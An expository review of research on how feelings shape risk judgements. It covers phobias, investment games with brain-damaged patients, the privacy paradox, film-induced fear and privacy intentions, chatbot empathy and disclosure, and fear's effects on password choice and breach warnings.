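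The other reply is that his beliefs may change when he reaches the doorway. The psychiatrist Aaron Beck described a man with a fear of flying who put the chance of a crash at 1 in 100,000 or less when he had no plans to travel. His estimate rose as a flight approached, and by take-off he thought his chances were about even. If he had cancelled at the airport, he would have been acting on his assessment at the time, even if it seemed strange to him a week later. A phobic person's honest estimate of danger, given in a quiet office, may therefore be a poor guide to what that person believes in front of the spider.

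If a researcher asks the man while he is at the door, and he says that the spider can't hurt him and that he ought to fetch his coat, but he then goes home without it, only risk-as-feelings explains what he does. A consequentialist could still say that the coat isn't worth a minute of terror. That explanation is less convincing when people try to stop themselves from giving in to fear. Loewenstein and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who documented the elaborate tactics people use to do this. A nervous parachutist who asks the instructor to push him if he freezes is good evidence of a conflict, because he expects to choose wrongly at the door of the plane and wants somebody to overrule him. Paying for therapy isn't good evidence, because anybody might pay to get rid of an unpleasant feeling.

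### Advice at low intensity, conflict at high intensity

Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the hypotheses mostly describe feelings of different strengths. Laboratory researchers usually induce mild emotions, for example by asking people to imagine something, and such feelings are likely to play what the 2001 article calls an "advisory" role. Clinicians see conflict between feeling and judgement more often because their patients' emotions are far stronger. Loewenstein and colleagues recommended studying people in places where emotions are already strong, such as a courtroom or a plane full of parachutists. Rick and Loewenstein similarly distinguish moderate feelings, which connect what people think with what they do, from very strong ones, which can prevent people from deliberating at all.

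On this reading the hypotheses don't conflict, and this fits what Schwarz and Clore say about misattribution. People can easily mistake a mild mood with no obvious cause for evidence, but the mood is seldom strong enough to stop them from doing what they think best. Terror is hard to attribute to the wrong cause, and it is also hard to resist.

But intensity is only a rough guide to whether a feeling informs a decision or overrides it. The people who drew from the large bowl went against their own knowledge of the odds, even though a bowl of jelly beans can't have aroused strong feelings. Strong fear can also inform a judgement, as when someone wakes in a panic at a noise and concludes that there is a burglar downstairs. Researchers have to ask separately whether a person accepts a feeling as evidence and whether the feeling affects what the person does.

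### What makes people consult a feeling?

People do not always rely on their feelings when they make a judgment. Greifeneder, Bless and Pham (2011) reviewed the research in *When do people rely on affective and cognitive feelings in judgment?* and grouped the conditions that influence whether people do so into five categories. They found that much the same conditions apply to affective feelings and to the sense that examples come easily to mind.

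Suppose a woman has a warm feeling about a flat she is viewing. She can use the feeling only if she notices it, so its strength and prominence matter. The feeling must also seem to come from the flat. If she remembers she got a pay rise that morning, she may discount the feeling. Pham reports that people misattribute a feeling more readily when its real source resembles the decision, so worry about a loan should affect her view of a mortgage more than her choice of curtains.

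The feeling must also seem relevant to the question. How the flat makes her feel is part of what she wants to know if she plans to live there, but the rent matters more if she plans to let it to strangers. People also differ in how far they trust their feelings, and experimenters can change this. Columbia Business School's *When to trust* describes a procedure in which some people recall two occasions when they trusted their feelings and things turned out well, while others recall ten. As in Schwarz's experiment on assertiveness, people treat the difficulty of finding ten as evidence, and they rely on their feelings less.

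A house buyer's judgement must also be open to influence from her feelings. If a surveyor reported a cracked foundation, her good feeling about the house would have little effect, but if she has seen only photographs, that feeling may be all she has to go on.

People rely on feelings more when they can't think hard. Pham cites experiments in which time pressure, distraction and mental load increased the influence of people's feelings about the options. When people choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad, for example, those with less capacity to think are more likely to choose the cake.

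Such experiments do little to separate the two hypotheses. A person trying to remember a string of digits may ask "How do I feel about it?" and judge the cake to be the better choice. Or she may know that she would be better off with the salad but lack the willpower to resist the cake, as in the formal model that Loewenstein helped to develop. She eats the cake in both cases, so the experimenter would have to ask her beforehand which one she thinks she should have.

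### When is a feeling good evidence?

Greifeneder and colleagues conclude in their review that using feelings as information is generally sensible. Pham, who also worked on the review, had argued four years earlier that any blanket verdict on whether emotion is rational would be misleading. These views are compatible if feelings are usually, but not always, related to what people are judging.

A feeling is good evidence of danger only if a person is more likely to have it when there is danger than when there isn't. Suppose a woman walks down 100 unfamiliar streets, ten of them dangerous. She feels uneasy in eight of the dangerous streets and nine of the 90 safe ones. When she feels uneasy, the chance that the street is dangerous is 8 in 17, or 47%, so she has good reason to turn back. Her brother is uneasy nearly everywhere, in eight of the dangerous streets and 72 of the safe ones. When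 he feels uneasy, the chance of danger is 8 in 80, or 10%, the same as before he felt anything, so his unease is not evidence of danger, even if it feels the same as his sister's.

The brother resembles the habitually anxious people in Gasper and Clore's experiments, who kept using their anxiety as evidence even when they had another explanation for it. His unease is also integral, since it is a response to the street. So a feeling can come from the thing being judged without being good evidence about it. The wedding guest's fear is about the plane, but if she has it before every flight, it can't help her tell a safe flight from a dangerous one.

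Feelings can also reflect one aspect of a situation but not another. In 2004, Hsee and Rottenstreich asked people how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. When dots represented the pandas, people offered much more for four than for one. When pictures represented them, people offered about the same for four as for one. Their feelings reflected that an appealing animal was in trouble, but not how many.

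Feelings have an advantage over analysis when people judge what they like. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found in 1991 that students who analysed why they liked different strawberry jams gave ratings further from the experts' than students who just tasted and rated them. Analysis seems to have drawn attention to features that were easy to describe but had little to do with the jam's quality.

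A harder case comes from an experiment by Rebecca Ratner and Kenneth Herbst, in which people invested with a broker who had a strong record and then got a disappointing result. Those who focused on their feelings tended to switch to a broker with a worse record. Pham doubts that this was clearly irrational, because past records are bad at predicting investment returns. But if years of results are a poor guide to future returns, a single disappointing result should be an even poorer one.

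Pham also distinguishes three meanings of "rational". People are logically rational when their beliefs and choices are consistent, materially rational when they serve their own interests, and ecologically rational when what they do serves moral, social or evolutionary purposes. A bystander who tackles an armed mugger out of anger may be acting against their own interests, yet few people would call the act irrational. The ecological standard is useful for such cases but very easy to meet. Even the man who leaves his coat behind meets it, because his fear could have served his ancestors well, although it doesn't help him in the doorway.

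### Patients who kept investing

Damasio described a patient with damage to the front of his brain who drove safely across a patch of ice where other drivers had panicked, braked and skidded. The patient felt no alarm, remembered not to brake, and steered gently. Loewenstein and colleagues argued in 2001 that patients like him lost money in the Iowa gambling task only because its designers had made the frightening decks lose money on average. If those decks had paid better on average, they argued, fear would have held healthy players back and the patients would have won.

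Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this idea with a simpler game in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005). Each player started with $20 and knew they would receive whatever was left at the end as a gift certificate. In each of 20 rounds, players could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar and tails paid $2.50, so each dollar bet was worth $1.25 on average. Someone who bet in every round had about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

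The researchers compared 15 patients who had damage in areas involved in emotion, such as the amygdala, with seven patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 19 healthy people:

| | Damage in emotion areas | Damage elsewhere | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which they invested | 83.7% | 60.7% | 57.6% |
| Invested after a loss | 85.2% | 37.1% | 40.5% |
| Invested after a win | 84.0% | 75.0% | 61.7% |
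| Average final amount | $25.70 | $20.07 | $22.80 |

All three groups invested often at first. The healthy players and the patients with damage elsewhere then grew more cautious, especially after losses, although one toss of a fair coin doesn't affect the next. The similarity between these two groups suggests that brain damage in general doesn't explain why the third group differed, though only seven patients had damage elsewhere.

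The investment rates are better evidence than the winnings, which depended partly on luck. At the rates in the table, the patients with damage in emotion areas should have finished with about $24.20 on average and the healthy players with about $22.90, a gap of $1.30. The actual gap was $2.90. The patients finished with more than the $25 expected from investing every time.

Shiv and colleagues attribute the healthy players' caution to emotion, but they did not measure players' feelings during the game or ask whether they thought investing was a good idea. A player who has just lost a dollar may take her disappointment as a sign investing is unwise, which would fit affect-as-information. Or she may know the next bet is still a good one and hold back anyway, which would fit risk-as-feelings. Or she may believe, without much emotion, that heads come in runs.

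The patients invested about as often after a loss as after a win, so they may simply have adjusted less to what had just happened. That insensitivity would hurt them in the Iowa game, where a heavy fine is evidence about the deck and a player who feels bad about that deck afterwards has learned something. It would help them in the coin-toss game, because a lost toss is no evidence about the next one. Shiv and colleagues also note that players knew the odds of the coin toss but had to discover those of the cards. The researchers did not know whether this difference explains why emotion seemed to help in one game and hurt in the other.

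*The dark side of emotion in decision-making* (Shiv, Loewenstein and Bechara, 2005), a companion study with the same kind of game, found that people with substance dependence also invested more advantageously than healthy people and earned more. Few people would take their decisions in general as a model. Shiv made the same point about the brain-damaged patients, telling the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that people with such injuries typically lose their jobs and friends.

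## Do feelings change what people disclose and protect online?

A driver says in a survey that she worries about companies tracking her. An hour later she installs an insurer's app that records where and how fast she drives, and taps "Allow" without reading the terms. If the app leaks this data, the harm may come years later, and she may never find out what caused it. She has so few facts about the risk that she might easily rely on her feelings to judge it.

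Most research on such decisions starts from a consequentialist theory called the privacy calculus. It holds that people weigh the benefits of disclosing personal data against the risks, and disclose it when the benefits seem greater. Suppose the driver expects the app to save her $40, and thinks it has a 1% chance of causing her $1,000 worth of trouble. The risk costs her $10 on average, which is less than she expects to save, so she shares her data.

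### Concern without caution

People often protect their privacy less than their stated concern suggests, which researchers call the privacy paradox. In an early experiment, people answered questions about their attitudes to sharing data, then shopped with help from a humanlike on-screen agent that asked increasingly sensitive questions. Few showed much reluctance to answer, however concerned they had said they were, according to a review by Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein (2015), *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information*. Sarah Spiekermann, who worked on the experiment, recalls that people loved the agent and "told it everything asked for".

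The privacy calculus can explain some of the gap between people's privacy concerns and their behavior, since someone can care about privacy in general and still think a particular trade is worthwhile. Acquisti and colleagues find this explanation incomplete, because the gap also appears when researchers ask about the specific information that people later reveal. Among the social media users in one study who were most concerned about strangers learning their sexual orientation, political views and partner's name, 48% publicly revealed their sexual orientation, 47% their politics and 21% their partner's name.

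Even these figures don't refute the calculus. A user may hate the thought of strangers reading her profile but accept it so that friends can find her. A field experiment with gift cards is harder to reconcile with the calculus. Shoppers at a mall received either a $10 card that nobody could trace to them or a $12 card linked to their names, and could then swap it for the other. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, but only 9.7% of those who started with the traceable card gave up $2 for anonymity. If shoppers had placed a fixed value on anonymity, the card they started with shouldn't have affected their choice.

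People do sometimes pay for privacy when they can see how well sellers protect it. In another experiment, people used their own credit cards to buy batteries or a sex toy through a special search engine. When the engine showed only prices, most bought from the cheapest seller. When it also showed how well each seller protected privacy, most paid about 5% more for better protection.

*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well language models could predict real users' answers about sharing data. The best model matched only 40.4% of the answers, and users' stated attitudes alone were often not the best predictor.

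### How feelings could produce the gap

Affect-as-information would explain the gap as a change in the driver's feelings. When she answers the survey question about tracking, she thinks of stalkers and identity theft, feels uneasy, and reports being very concerned. When she installs the app, she is looking at a cheerful screen and thinking about her discount. She takes her pleasant feeling as a sign that sharing is safe, so at that moment she really thinks the risk is small.

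Under risk-as-feelings, she may believe as strongly as before that the insurer could misuse her data, but the belief doesn't frighten her, so it does little to stop her. Unlike the wedding guest, who is more afraid than her own assessment warrants, she is less afraid than hers warrants. A data leak is hard to picture, may be years away, and resembles nothing that evolution prepared people to fear. Acquisti and colleagues note that people react quickly when a stranger stands too close or openly listens to their conversation, but are often unsure how much to worry about their data.

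A researcher could ask the driver how risky the app is just before she taps "Allow". A low estimate would support affect-as-information, and a high one would support risk-as-feelings. But the gap may have other causes, such as giving too much weight to the present. People who do this will take a discount today and neglect a later harm, whether or not they feel anything about the app.

### A horror film, a comedy and a privacy questionnaire

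Researchers have tested whether feelings matter by trying to change them. Nwadike and Groß (2020), in *Investigation of the Effect of Incidental Fear Privacy Behavioral Intention*, studied about 330 people in three samples: 60 at Newcastle University, 39 on the online work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, and roughly 230 on Prolific, a similar platform.

All participants first watched a scene from a nature film about Alaska, meant to leave them in a neutral state. They later watched a frightening scene from *The Shining* and a funny one from *When Harry Met Sally*, on separate days and in random order. After each clip, they completed a questionnaire on their privacy behavioural intentions, meaning what they said they would disclose, transact and protect online. Most of the questions concerned protection, and only two concerned disclosure.

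They then answered 15 items from the PANAS-X, a standard emotion questionnaire on which people rate how strongly they have various feelings, from 1 (very slightly or not at all) to 5 (extremely). Nwadike and Groß used its scales for fear and for joviality, or cheerfulness. The average intention scores were:

| State | All privacy intentions | Intention to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.10 | 4.15 |
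| Fearful | 4.18 | 4.28 |
| Happy | 4.18 | 4.27 |

Compared with the neutral state, overall intentions were slightly higher after the horror clip (g = 0.10, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.16) and after the comedy (g = 0.09, 0.03 to 0.16). The intention to protect rose by 0.13 after the horror clip and 0.12 after the comedy. Intentions to disclose and to transact did not change significantly. Overall intentions were practically the same under fear and happiness (g = 0.01, −0.05 to 0.06).

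Both hypotheses suggest that frightened people should be more cautious than happy ones. If people treat fear as evidence, it should make the internet seem more dangerous, and if fear acts directly on behaviour, it should make people more careful. Neither hypothesis obviously predicts that a comedy will make people as careful as a horror film does.

The order of the clips may explain the result. Everyone answered the privacy questions in the neutral state first. By the second and third time, they had already spent time thinking about privacy, which could have made them keener to protect it whatever they had just watched. Nwadike and Groß randomised the order of the horror and comedy clips, so the comparison between those two doesn't have this problem. They cared most about this comparison, and they found no difference.

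Nwadike and Groß suggest that arousal increases the intention to protect, because fear and happiness both involve high arousal. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. Their diagram of emotions gives it only limited support. The diagram arranges feelings in a circle, with pure pleasantness at 0° and pure arousal at 90°. "Afraid" is at 110°, close to pure arousal, but "happy" is at 10°, where arousal is low. The joviality scale does include livelier feelings, such as excitement at 50°. A film that leaves people calm and contented would provide a better test, because arousal couldn't explain a rise in their intention to protect.

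### How frightened were they?

The lack of a difference between fear and happiness would mean more if the horror clip had frightened people. These were the average PANAS-X scores:

| Sample | Fear after horror | Fear after comedy | Joviality after horror | Joviality after comedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcastle | 1.55 | 1.13 | 2.71 | 3.27 |
| Mechanical Turk | 1.43 | 1.53 | 2.37 | 2.23 |
| Prolific | 1.59 | 1.25 | 2.09 | 2.40 |

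In all three samples, people who had just watched *The Shining* reported more joviality than fear. Some already knew the film, and a few said they had enjoyed the scene. On Mechanical Turk, people reported, if anything, more fear after the comedy than after *The Shining*. People completed the PANAS-X after the privacy questions, so they may have been more frightened while answering those, but their scores give little reason to think they were very frightened.

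Across the samples, fear differed by only 0.31 points between the two clips. If only fear affected intentions, and did so in proportion to its strength, going from no fear to extreme fear could lower intentions by about 0.6 standard deviations, raise them by about 0.8, or do anything in between, and still fit the confidence interval. The study therefore shows that slight unease makes little difference, as Alempaki and colleagues also found in their investment experiments.

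Intentions are also an awkward measure here, because the privacy paradox is a gap between what people say and what they do. A film could change people's answers without changing their privacy settings, or the reverse.

The study also does not test affect-as-information, because Nwadike and Groß did not vary what people thought had caused their feelings. They could have warned half the participants about the lingering effects of horror films, as Welch could have warned the joke-tellers. But fear made no detectable difference compared with happiness, so there was no detectable effect that a warning could remove. People who have just watched a horror scene also know why they are on edge and may discount the feeling without being told, so the result is fairly easy to reconcile with affect-as-information.

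Kitkowska, Wästlund and Martucci (2020), in *(In)escapable Affect*, avoided order effects by showing each person only one video. They had some reason to expect an effect. They cite Coopamootoo and Groß (2017), *Why Privacy Is All But Forgotten*, as finding that unpleasant feelings strengthen people's attitude towards privacy and weaken their attitude towards sharing, while pleasant feelings do the opposite.

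Kitkowska and colleagues showed 474 participants about a minute of unpleasant, neutral or pleasant clips, which changed their reported feelings as intended. They also asked permission to pass participants' survey answers to third parties or post them on social media, which is closer to a real disclosure than a question about future intentions. Willingness to share did not differ significantly between the groups, even though the researchers had removed people who reported similar levels of positive, neutral and negative feeling, which should have made an effect easier to find.

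The researchers found that privacy concerns and personality were more strongly related to willingness to share in the neutral group, and they suggest that these influences weaken when feelings drive the decision. This would fit risk-as-feelings, but we would then also expect the pleasant and unpleasant videos to shift willingness to share in different directions, and there was little sign of that.

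### Does fear make people feel helpless?

Fear could also affect disclosure and protection differently. Someone who is afraid of identity theft may stop filling in forms but leave her settings unchanged because she doubts that she can change them properly. Coopamootoo (2018), in *Fearful users' privacy intentions*, studied this possibility by measuring self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can solve problems.

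Coopamootoo surveyed 175 people and ran an experiment with 200 more, who recalled a frightening or happy event and wrote 150 words about it. Across both studies, more fearful people had lower self-efficacy. They were less inclined to disclose information, but also less inclined to protect it. In Coopamootoo's statistical model, fear or happiness affects self-efficacy, which then affects the intention to protect information. Coopamootoo concluded that a culture of fear online could leave people less able to protect their privacy.

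Nwadike and Groß, who had worked with Coopamootoo on the design that all of them used, reject this conclusion. Their best objection is that people completed the self-efficacy questionnaire before they recalled the frightening or happy event, so the emotion could not have caused their answers. They add that the correlations were small, at 0.3 or less, and that Coopamootoo measured emotion from the tone of what people wrote, which may not reflect how they felt. They also assume that Coopamootoo tried many models without correcting for the number of tests, and call the causal result a false positive.

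The timing alone means the experiment did not show that fear lowers self-efficacy. The suspicion about multiple models is only an inference. The correlations may still be real, since people who are often afraid may also have little confidence, but then fear need not be the cause. It remains plausible that fear lowers self-efficacy. The effect would resemble a result from the state fair in the 1960s, where the most frightening film about lung cancer made visitors less willing to have an X-ray.

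### Liking the app

The driver's feelings about the app are integral, unlike the incidental affect that films produce, and she has less reason to dismiss them. Early studies of such feelings mostly measured them and looked for correlations. Robin Wakefield's 2013 work on affect and online disclosure, for example, related users' feelings to their trust. Such a correlation can't show which came first, since people may like a website because they trust it. Wakefield called for experiments that vary how much positive affect a site produces.

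Kehr, Kowatsch and colleagues (2015), in *Blissfully Ignorant*, ran an experiment with 186 Americans and 228 Swiss, using a planned insurance app much like the driver's. Some people saw a screenshot that had made earlier volunteers feel good, and others saw one that had left those volunteers unmoved. The researchers also varied whether the app would collect sensitive data, such as location and speeding, or fairly harmless data, such as the age of the car.

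Everyone then rated the risks and benefits of sharing the data. The table shows how much each group's perceived risk differed, in standard deviations, from that of people who saw the neutral screenshot and the harmless data. The last American figure is the sum of the separate effects that Kehr and colleagues report.

| | Neutral screenshot, sensitive data | Appealing screenshot, harmless data | Appealing screenshot, sensitive data |
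|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Switzerland | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

People who saw the neutral screenshot thought sharing sensitive data was riskier than sharing less sensitive data, although the Swiss result fell just short of significance. Among people who saw the appealing screenshot, the kind of data hardly affected how risky sharing seemed. Kehr and colleagues compare this to how people who saw pictures of pandas ignored how many there were.

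They also conclude that an attractive design leads people to underestimate risks, but only the American results support this. In the United States, the appealing screenshot reduced the perceived risk of sharing sensitive data from 0.20 to 0.03. In Switzerland, it didn't change the perceived risk of sharing sensitive data, and it made sharing harmless data seem riskier. Perhaps some Swiss participants distrusted an insurer with a cute app. The screenshot had no detectable effect on perceived benefits, although the affect heuristic predicts that people who like an app will think it both safer and more useful.

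The same experiment helps explain the privacy paradox. General concern about privacy and general trust in online services together accounted for only 19% of the variation in Americans' intentions to share their data, and 15% for Swiss participants. Adding people's judgements of this particular app raised the figures to 58% and 50%. Some of that increase probably comes from asking similar questions a few minutes apart. But the result suggests that much of the gap between people's general concern and what they disclose arises because they judge each request separately, as the privacy calculus allows.

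### "How BAD Are U???"

Loewenstein has also studied what people actually reveal. In *Strangers on a Plane* (2011), Leslie John, Alessandro Acquisti and Loewenstein asked people whether they had done various embarrassing or illegal things, and varied features of the survey that should not make an admission any safer.

In one experiment, 890 visitors to the *New York Times* website answered questions about behaviour such as cheating on their taxes. Some were asked directly whether they had done each thing. Others rated how unethical each behaviour was, using one scale if they had ever done it and another if they hadn't, so that the admission seemed like an afterthought. People admitted to 24% of the intrusive items when asked indirectly and 19% when asked directly. For harmless items, such as littering, the wording made no significant difference.

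In the next experiment, 200 students at Carnegie Mellon University answered 15 intrusive questions on one of three web pages. The first had a cartoon devil and the title "How BAD Are U???" in red letters. The second was plain, and the third had the university's crest and the title "Carnegie Mellon University Executive Council Survey on Ethical Behaviors". Students admitted to 28% of the items on the devil page, 21% on the plain page and 17% on the official page. They also reported less concern about their privacy on the devil page.

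Other students rated the devil page as a much less secure place to send sensitive information than the official one, averaging 7.5 out of 35 against 20.9. People therefore revealed more on the page that looked less secure. This resembles risk-as-feelings, in which a person knows about a danger but isn't worried by it. However, the people who confessed on the devil page were not the ones who rated its security, and they may never have considered it or may have thought it was fine.

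Students also had a sensible reason to be careful on the official page. A student who admits to selling marijuana in a survey by the university's executive council might fear disciplinary action, and a secure connection would not ease that fear. This can't explain the whole result, because students also admitted to more on the devil page than on the plain one, and all the students had been told that Carnegie Mellon researchers were running the survey.

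Another experiment tested whether the devil page made bad behaviour seem cool. The page didn't change students' ratings of how cool the behaviour was, but it made the questions seem slightly less intrusive (2.1 against 2.2 on a four-point scale). Affect-as-information could explain this if students felt relaxed on the silly page and took the feeling as a sign that the questions were harmless. But John and colleagues measured concern about privacy, not mood, so we don't know how relaxed anyone felt.

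In the last experiment, people first completed an apparently separate task. Those who identified endangered fish later admitted to more on the devil page than on the official one (33% against 29%). Those who identified phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords and card details, admitted to about as much on either page. This doesn't show that people had been misreading their feelings, because the phishing task gave them a reason to worry. The result looks a little like that of Schwarz and Clore's survey, but there a passing question about the weather removed the weather's effect by pointing people to an irrelevant cause of their mood.

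Reassurance can also make people worry. Eleanor Singer, Hans-Juergen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz reported in 1992 that people were less willing to complete a questionnaire when researchers promised confidentiality. The promise draws attention to the risk of answering, even though it lowers that risk.

Acquisti and colleagues also report that people disclose more intimate things in a comfortable, softly lit room than in a chilly concrete one under fluorescent lights. The softly lit room would be a good place to run the missing test of affect-as-information. An experimenter could tell some people there that the soft lighting makes visitors feel at ease. If they then disclosed less than people who were told nothing about the lighting, the people who weren't told were probably treating their ease as a sign that it was safe to talk.

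### Confiding in machines

Chatbots that respond warmly to what people tell them are a newer counterpart to the comfortable room. Several experiments have found that people reveal more to a computer that reveals something about itself. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, describe studies in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. The effect depends on whether the chatbot's disclosure seems relevant and appropriate, according to *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026). It may also have little to do with how people feel, since responding to a personal disclosure with one's own is a social habit.

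*A Robot That Listens* (2025) reports weaker results from an experiment in which about 60 people talked to a robot. The robot either behaved normally, gave signs of attention that matched the mood of what they said, or did this and also used active listening. People saw the more responsive robots as better listeners, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how much information, thought or feeling they disclosed. A separate test for a steady increase across the three versions was barely significant for information (p = 0.049) and feelings (p = 0.046), and not significant for thoughts.

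Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathic. Most thought a chatbot couldn't share their emotions or care about them. They still told chatbots very sensitive things, because the chatbots seemed to understand their situation and gave useful help. Being understood is pleasant, and the feeling may make a conversation seem safer than it is. But a person who describes her illness in detail also gets better advice, which is an ordinary benefit in the privacy calculus. To tell whether the feeling or the better advice leads people to disclose, an experimenter would need a second chatbot that gives equally good advice in a cold tone.

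## How do feelings affect security behaviour, from passwords to phishing?

A chatbot's warm manner may lead people to confide in it without anyone planning it. Fraudsters who write emails in a bank's name and security managers who try to scare staff into choosing better passwords deliberately try to arouse particular feelings. Their messages may change how dangerous something seems, or change what people do without affecting their view of the danger.

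### Which online dangers do people dread?

In *Risk perceptions of cyber-security and precautionary behaviour* (2017), van Schaik, Jeske and colleagues asked 436 students in Britain and the United States to rate 16 online hazards, including viruses, phishing and identity theft. The students used seven-point scales for risk, benefit and nine other qualities, such as dread and the severity of the consequences. Identity theft and keyloggers (programs that record what someone types) scored highest for risk, dread and severity. Cookies, the small files that let websites recognise a visitor, were among the hazards that worried students least.

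Students who dreaded the hazards more also tended to think them riskier. But in the full statistical model, which held the other ratings constant, more dread went with slightly less perceived risk. Removing the ratings of severity and catastrophic potential (how many people a hazard could harm at once) changed the coefficient for dread from −0.09 to 0.03. Dread added little to the prediction of perceived risk once the model accounted for how much damage students expected.

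This result seems to count against affect-as-information, which predicts that dread makes a hazard seem riskier. But dread may also make the expected damage seem worse, and if so, holding severity constant hides part of dread's effect. A student can also rate identity theft as dreadful without feeling any dread at that moment, so the rating may not measure the feeling.

In *Risk as affect*, van Schaik, Renaud and colleagues (2020) objected that research on the affect heuristic had inferred affect from ratings of risk and benefit instead of measuring it. They measured all three in two studies of cybersecurity, with 63 and 233 people, and found evidence that the affect heuristic influences how risky people think online hazards are. This supports the general idea behind affect-as-information, at least for integral feelings. It doesn't show whether fear can override a judgement of risk, because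 that judgement was the outcome being studied.

Perceived risk may also be only weakly related to how people protect themselves. In the 2017 survey, students' ratings explained only about 3 to 4% of the variation in their use of anti-virus and anti-spyware software. Students who felt more in control of the risk from viruses used anti-virus software slightly more often, but perhaps they felt in control because they had the software.

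This could support risk-as-feelings if the students knew about the dangers but didn't fear them, though there are more ordinary explanations, such as computers that come with anti-virus software pre-installed. A 2014 experiment by Anthony Vance and his colleagues, which van Schaik and colleagues cite, is more suggestive. They found that people's stated view of the risk predicted their security behaviour only after a simulated malware incident had brought security to mind. The incident may have turned an abstract belief into alarm, or it may just as easily have reminded people of a belief they already held but weren't thinking about.

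### Choosing a password while afraid

Fordyce, Green and Groß (2020), in *Investigation of the Effect of Fear and Stress on Password Choice*, tested how fear affects actual behaviour. They recruited 34 people, mostly students, to register on a website that would hold sensitive information about them, such as personality test results. The participants watched two clips on separate days, in random order. One was a scene from *The Silence of the Lambs* in which an FBI agent searches a dark basement for a killer, and the other was the comedy clip that Nwadike and Groß also used.

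After each film, the participants chose a password. On the second visit, the experimenters claimed that participants needed a new one because of a security incident, and the website would not accept the old one. The participants didn't learn until the end that the study was about passwords.

The researchers measured password strength with zxcvbn, a program that estimates how many guesses an attacker would need. They took the base-10 logarithm of that number, so each extra point means ten times as many guesses. Passwords averaged 6.39 after the frightening film and 6.74 after the comedy, or roughly 2.5 million and 5.5 million guesses. The second figure is more than double the first, but passwords vary so much that the standardised effect is only −0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.45 to 0.23).

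The film did frighten people. Their average fear score was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 1.12 after the comedy and only about 1.5 after *The Shining* in the privacy study. The weak result may well come from the small sample, then, and not from a weak film. The confidence interval, converted back into guesses, runs from fear making a password about 25 times easier to crack to fear making it about five times harder.

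Fordyce and colleagues had planned their study to detect an effect of 0.5. The interval excludes an effect that large in either direction, but not a harmful effect of 0.2 or 0.3, which might matter to a company with thousands of employees. The researchers calculate that a study would need about 1,300 people to detect an effect of 0.1 with 95% power.

There is also no obvious prediction from either hypothesis here. If people take fear as evidence about the website, a frightened person should choose a stronger password, unless she traces her fear to the film. If fear acts on behaviour directly, it could make her more careful or make her want to finish the form quickly. Participants could also reuse a password from another site, which would leave little for fear to influence.

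A second experiment tested 50 students on two days, one of them stressful. On the stressful day, they repeatedly subtracted 7 from 9,095, and later 13 from 5,245, starting again whenever they made a mistake. They also squeezed a handgrip for two and a half minutes while an experimenter stood behind them, took notes and told them off if their grip weakened. On the other day, they did additions with no penalty for mistakes and let go of the handgrip when it became uncomfortable.

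The stressful version made participants much more anxious (g = 0.88), but password strength was almost the same, at 7.96 against 7.95 (g = 0.01, −0.31 to 0.33). This interval is also wide enough to include roughly a sixfold change in the number of guesses in either direction.

Fordyce and colleagues compare these results with a 2016 experiment led by Groß, in which people who reported being mentally depleted chose much weaker passwords. That would fit the willpower model, since inventing a good password takes more effort than reusing the usual one. But the 2016 analysis grouped people by how depleted they said they were, and people who arrive tired may differ in other ways from people who don't. The wider theory that willpower runs down has also fared badly in replications.

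Any fear the fake security incident caused was about the thing people were protecting. Pooling both experiments, the researchers report slightly stronger passwords after the incident (g = 0.22, −0.06 to 0.50) and suggest that fear of another breach may have motivated people. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference isn't statistically significant, nobody measured how frightening the incident was, and the averages reported for the fear experiment show the opposite, falling from 6.79 for the first password to 6.43 for the second.

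### Frightening people and telling them what to do

Fear appeals usually combine a frightening warning with practical advice that isn't frightening. For example, a security notice can include a warning that criminals are testing your leaked password on hundreds of other accounts, along with instructions for changing the password in a few minutes.

Most fear appeals in security follow protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in the 1970s. The theory holds that people judge a threat by how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them. They judge the recommended action by whether it would work, whether they could carry it out, and how much money, time and effort it would take. They are most motivated to protect themselves when the threat seems serious and the action seems effective and manageable without much expense or trouble.

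Almost everything in that list is a belief, and an expected utility theorist could accept most of it. This helps explain why security researchers have so often sent out questionnaires that ask about beliefs but not fear. Fordyce and colleagues report that Boss and colleagues found in 2015 that most earlier studies of fear appeals in security had not measured fear directly. Other researchers dispute whether Rogers's theory requires measuring it, but the omission matters for risk-as-feelings either way. Without a measure of fear, researchers can't tell whether a warning got someone to change her password by frightening her or by telling her something she didn't know.

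A large trial separated the two kinds of content, though it too measured beliefs rather than fear. Zou, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory*, looked up participants' email addresses in Have I Been Pwned, a public database of stolen login details. They then told each of 1,386 people about a real breach that had exposed one of their passwords and recommended changing it. Some also read about the risks, some read instructions, and some read both. Two weeks later, the researchers asked whether people had changed the password.

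| Message | Intended to change the password | Said they had changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 58.2% | 22.7% |
| With the risks | 67.3% | 28.0% |
| With instructions | 62.9% | 27.3% |
| With both | 62.3% | 31.1% |

Reading only about the risks raised intentions compared with the bare recommendation (p = 0.02), and reading both texts raised reported changes (p = 0.02). Zou and colleagues conclude that such messages are useful but not enough. Even that may be too generous, because tests across all four groups found no significant difference in intentions or actions. The researchers had planned the six comparisons with the bare recommendation in advance, but did not correct for multiple comparisons. With a strict correction, neither increase would be significant.

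The messages also changed fewer beliefs than intended. People who read about the risks thought they were more vulnerable but didn't think a breach was any more serious. The instructions didn't make people more confident that they could change a password. Oddly, the text about risks, rather than the instructions, made people think that changing a password would help.

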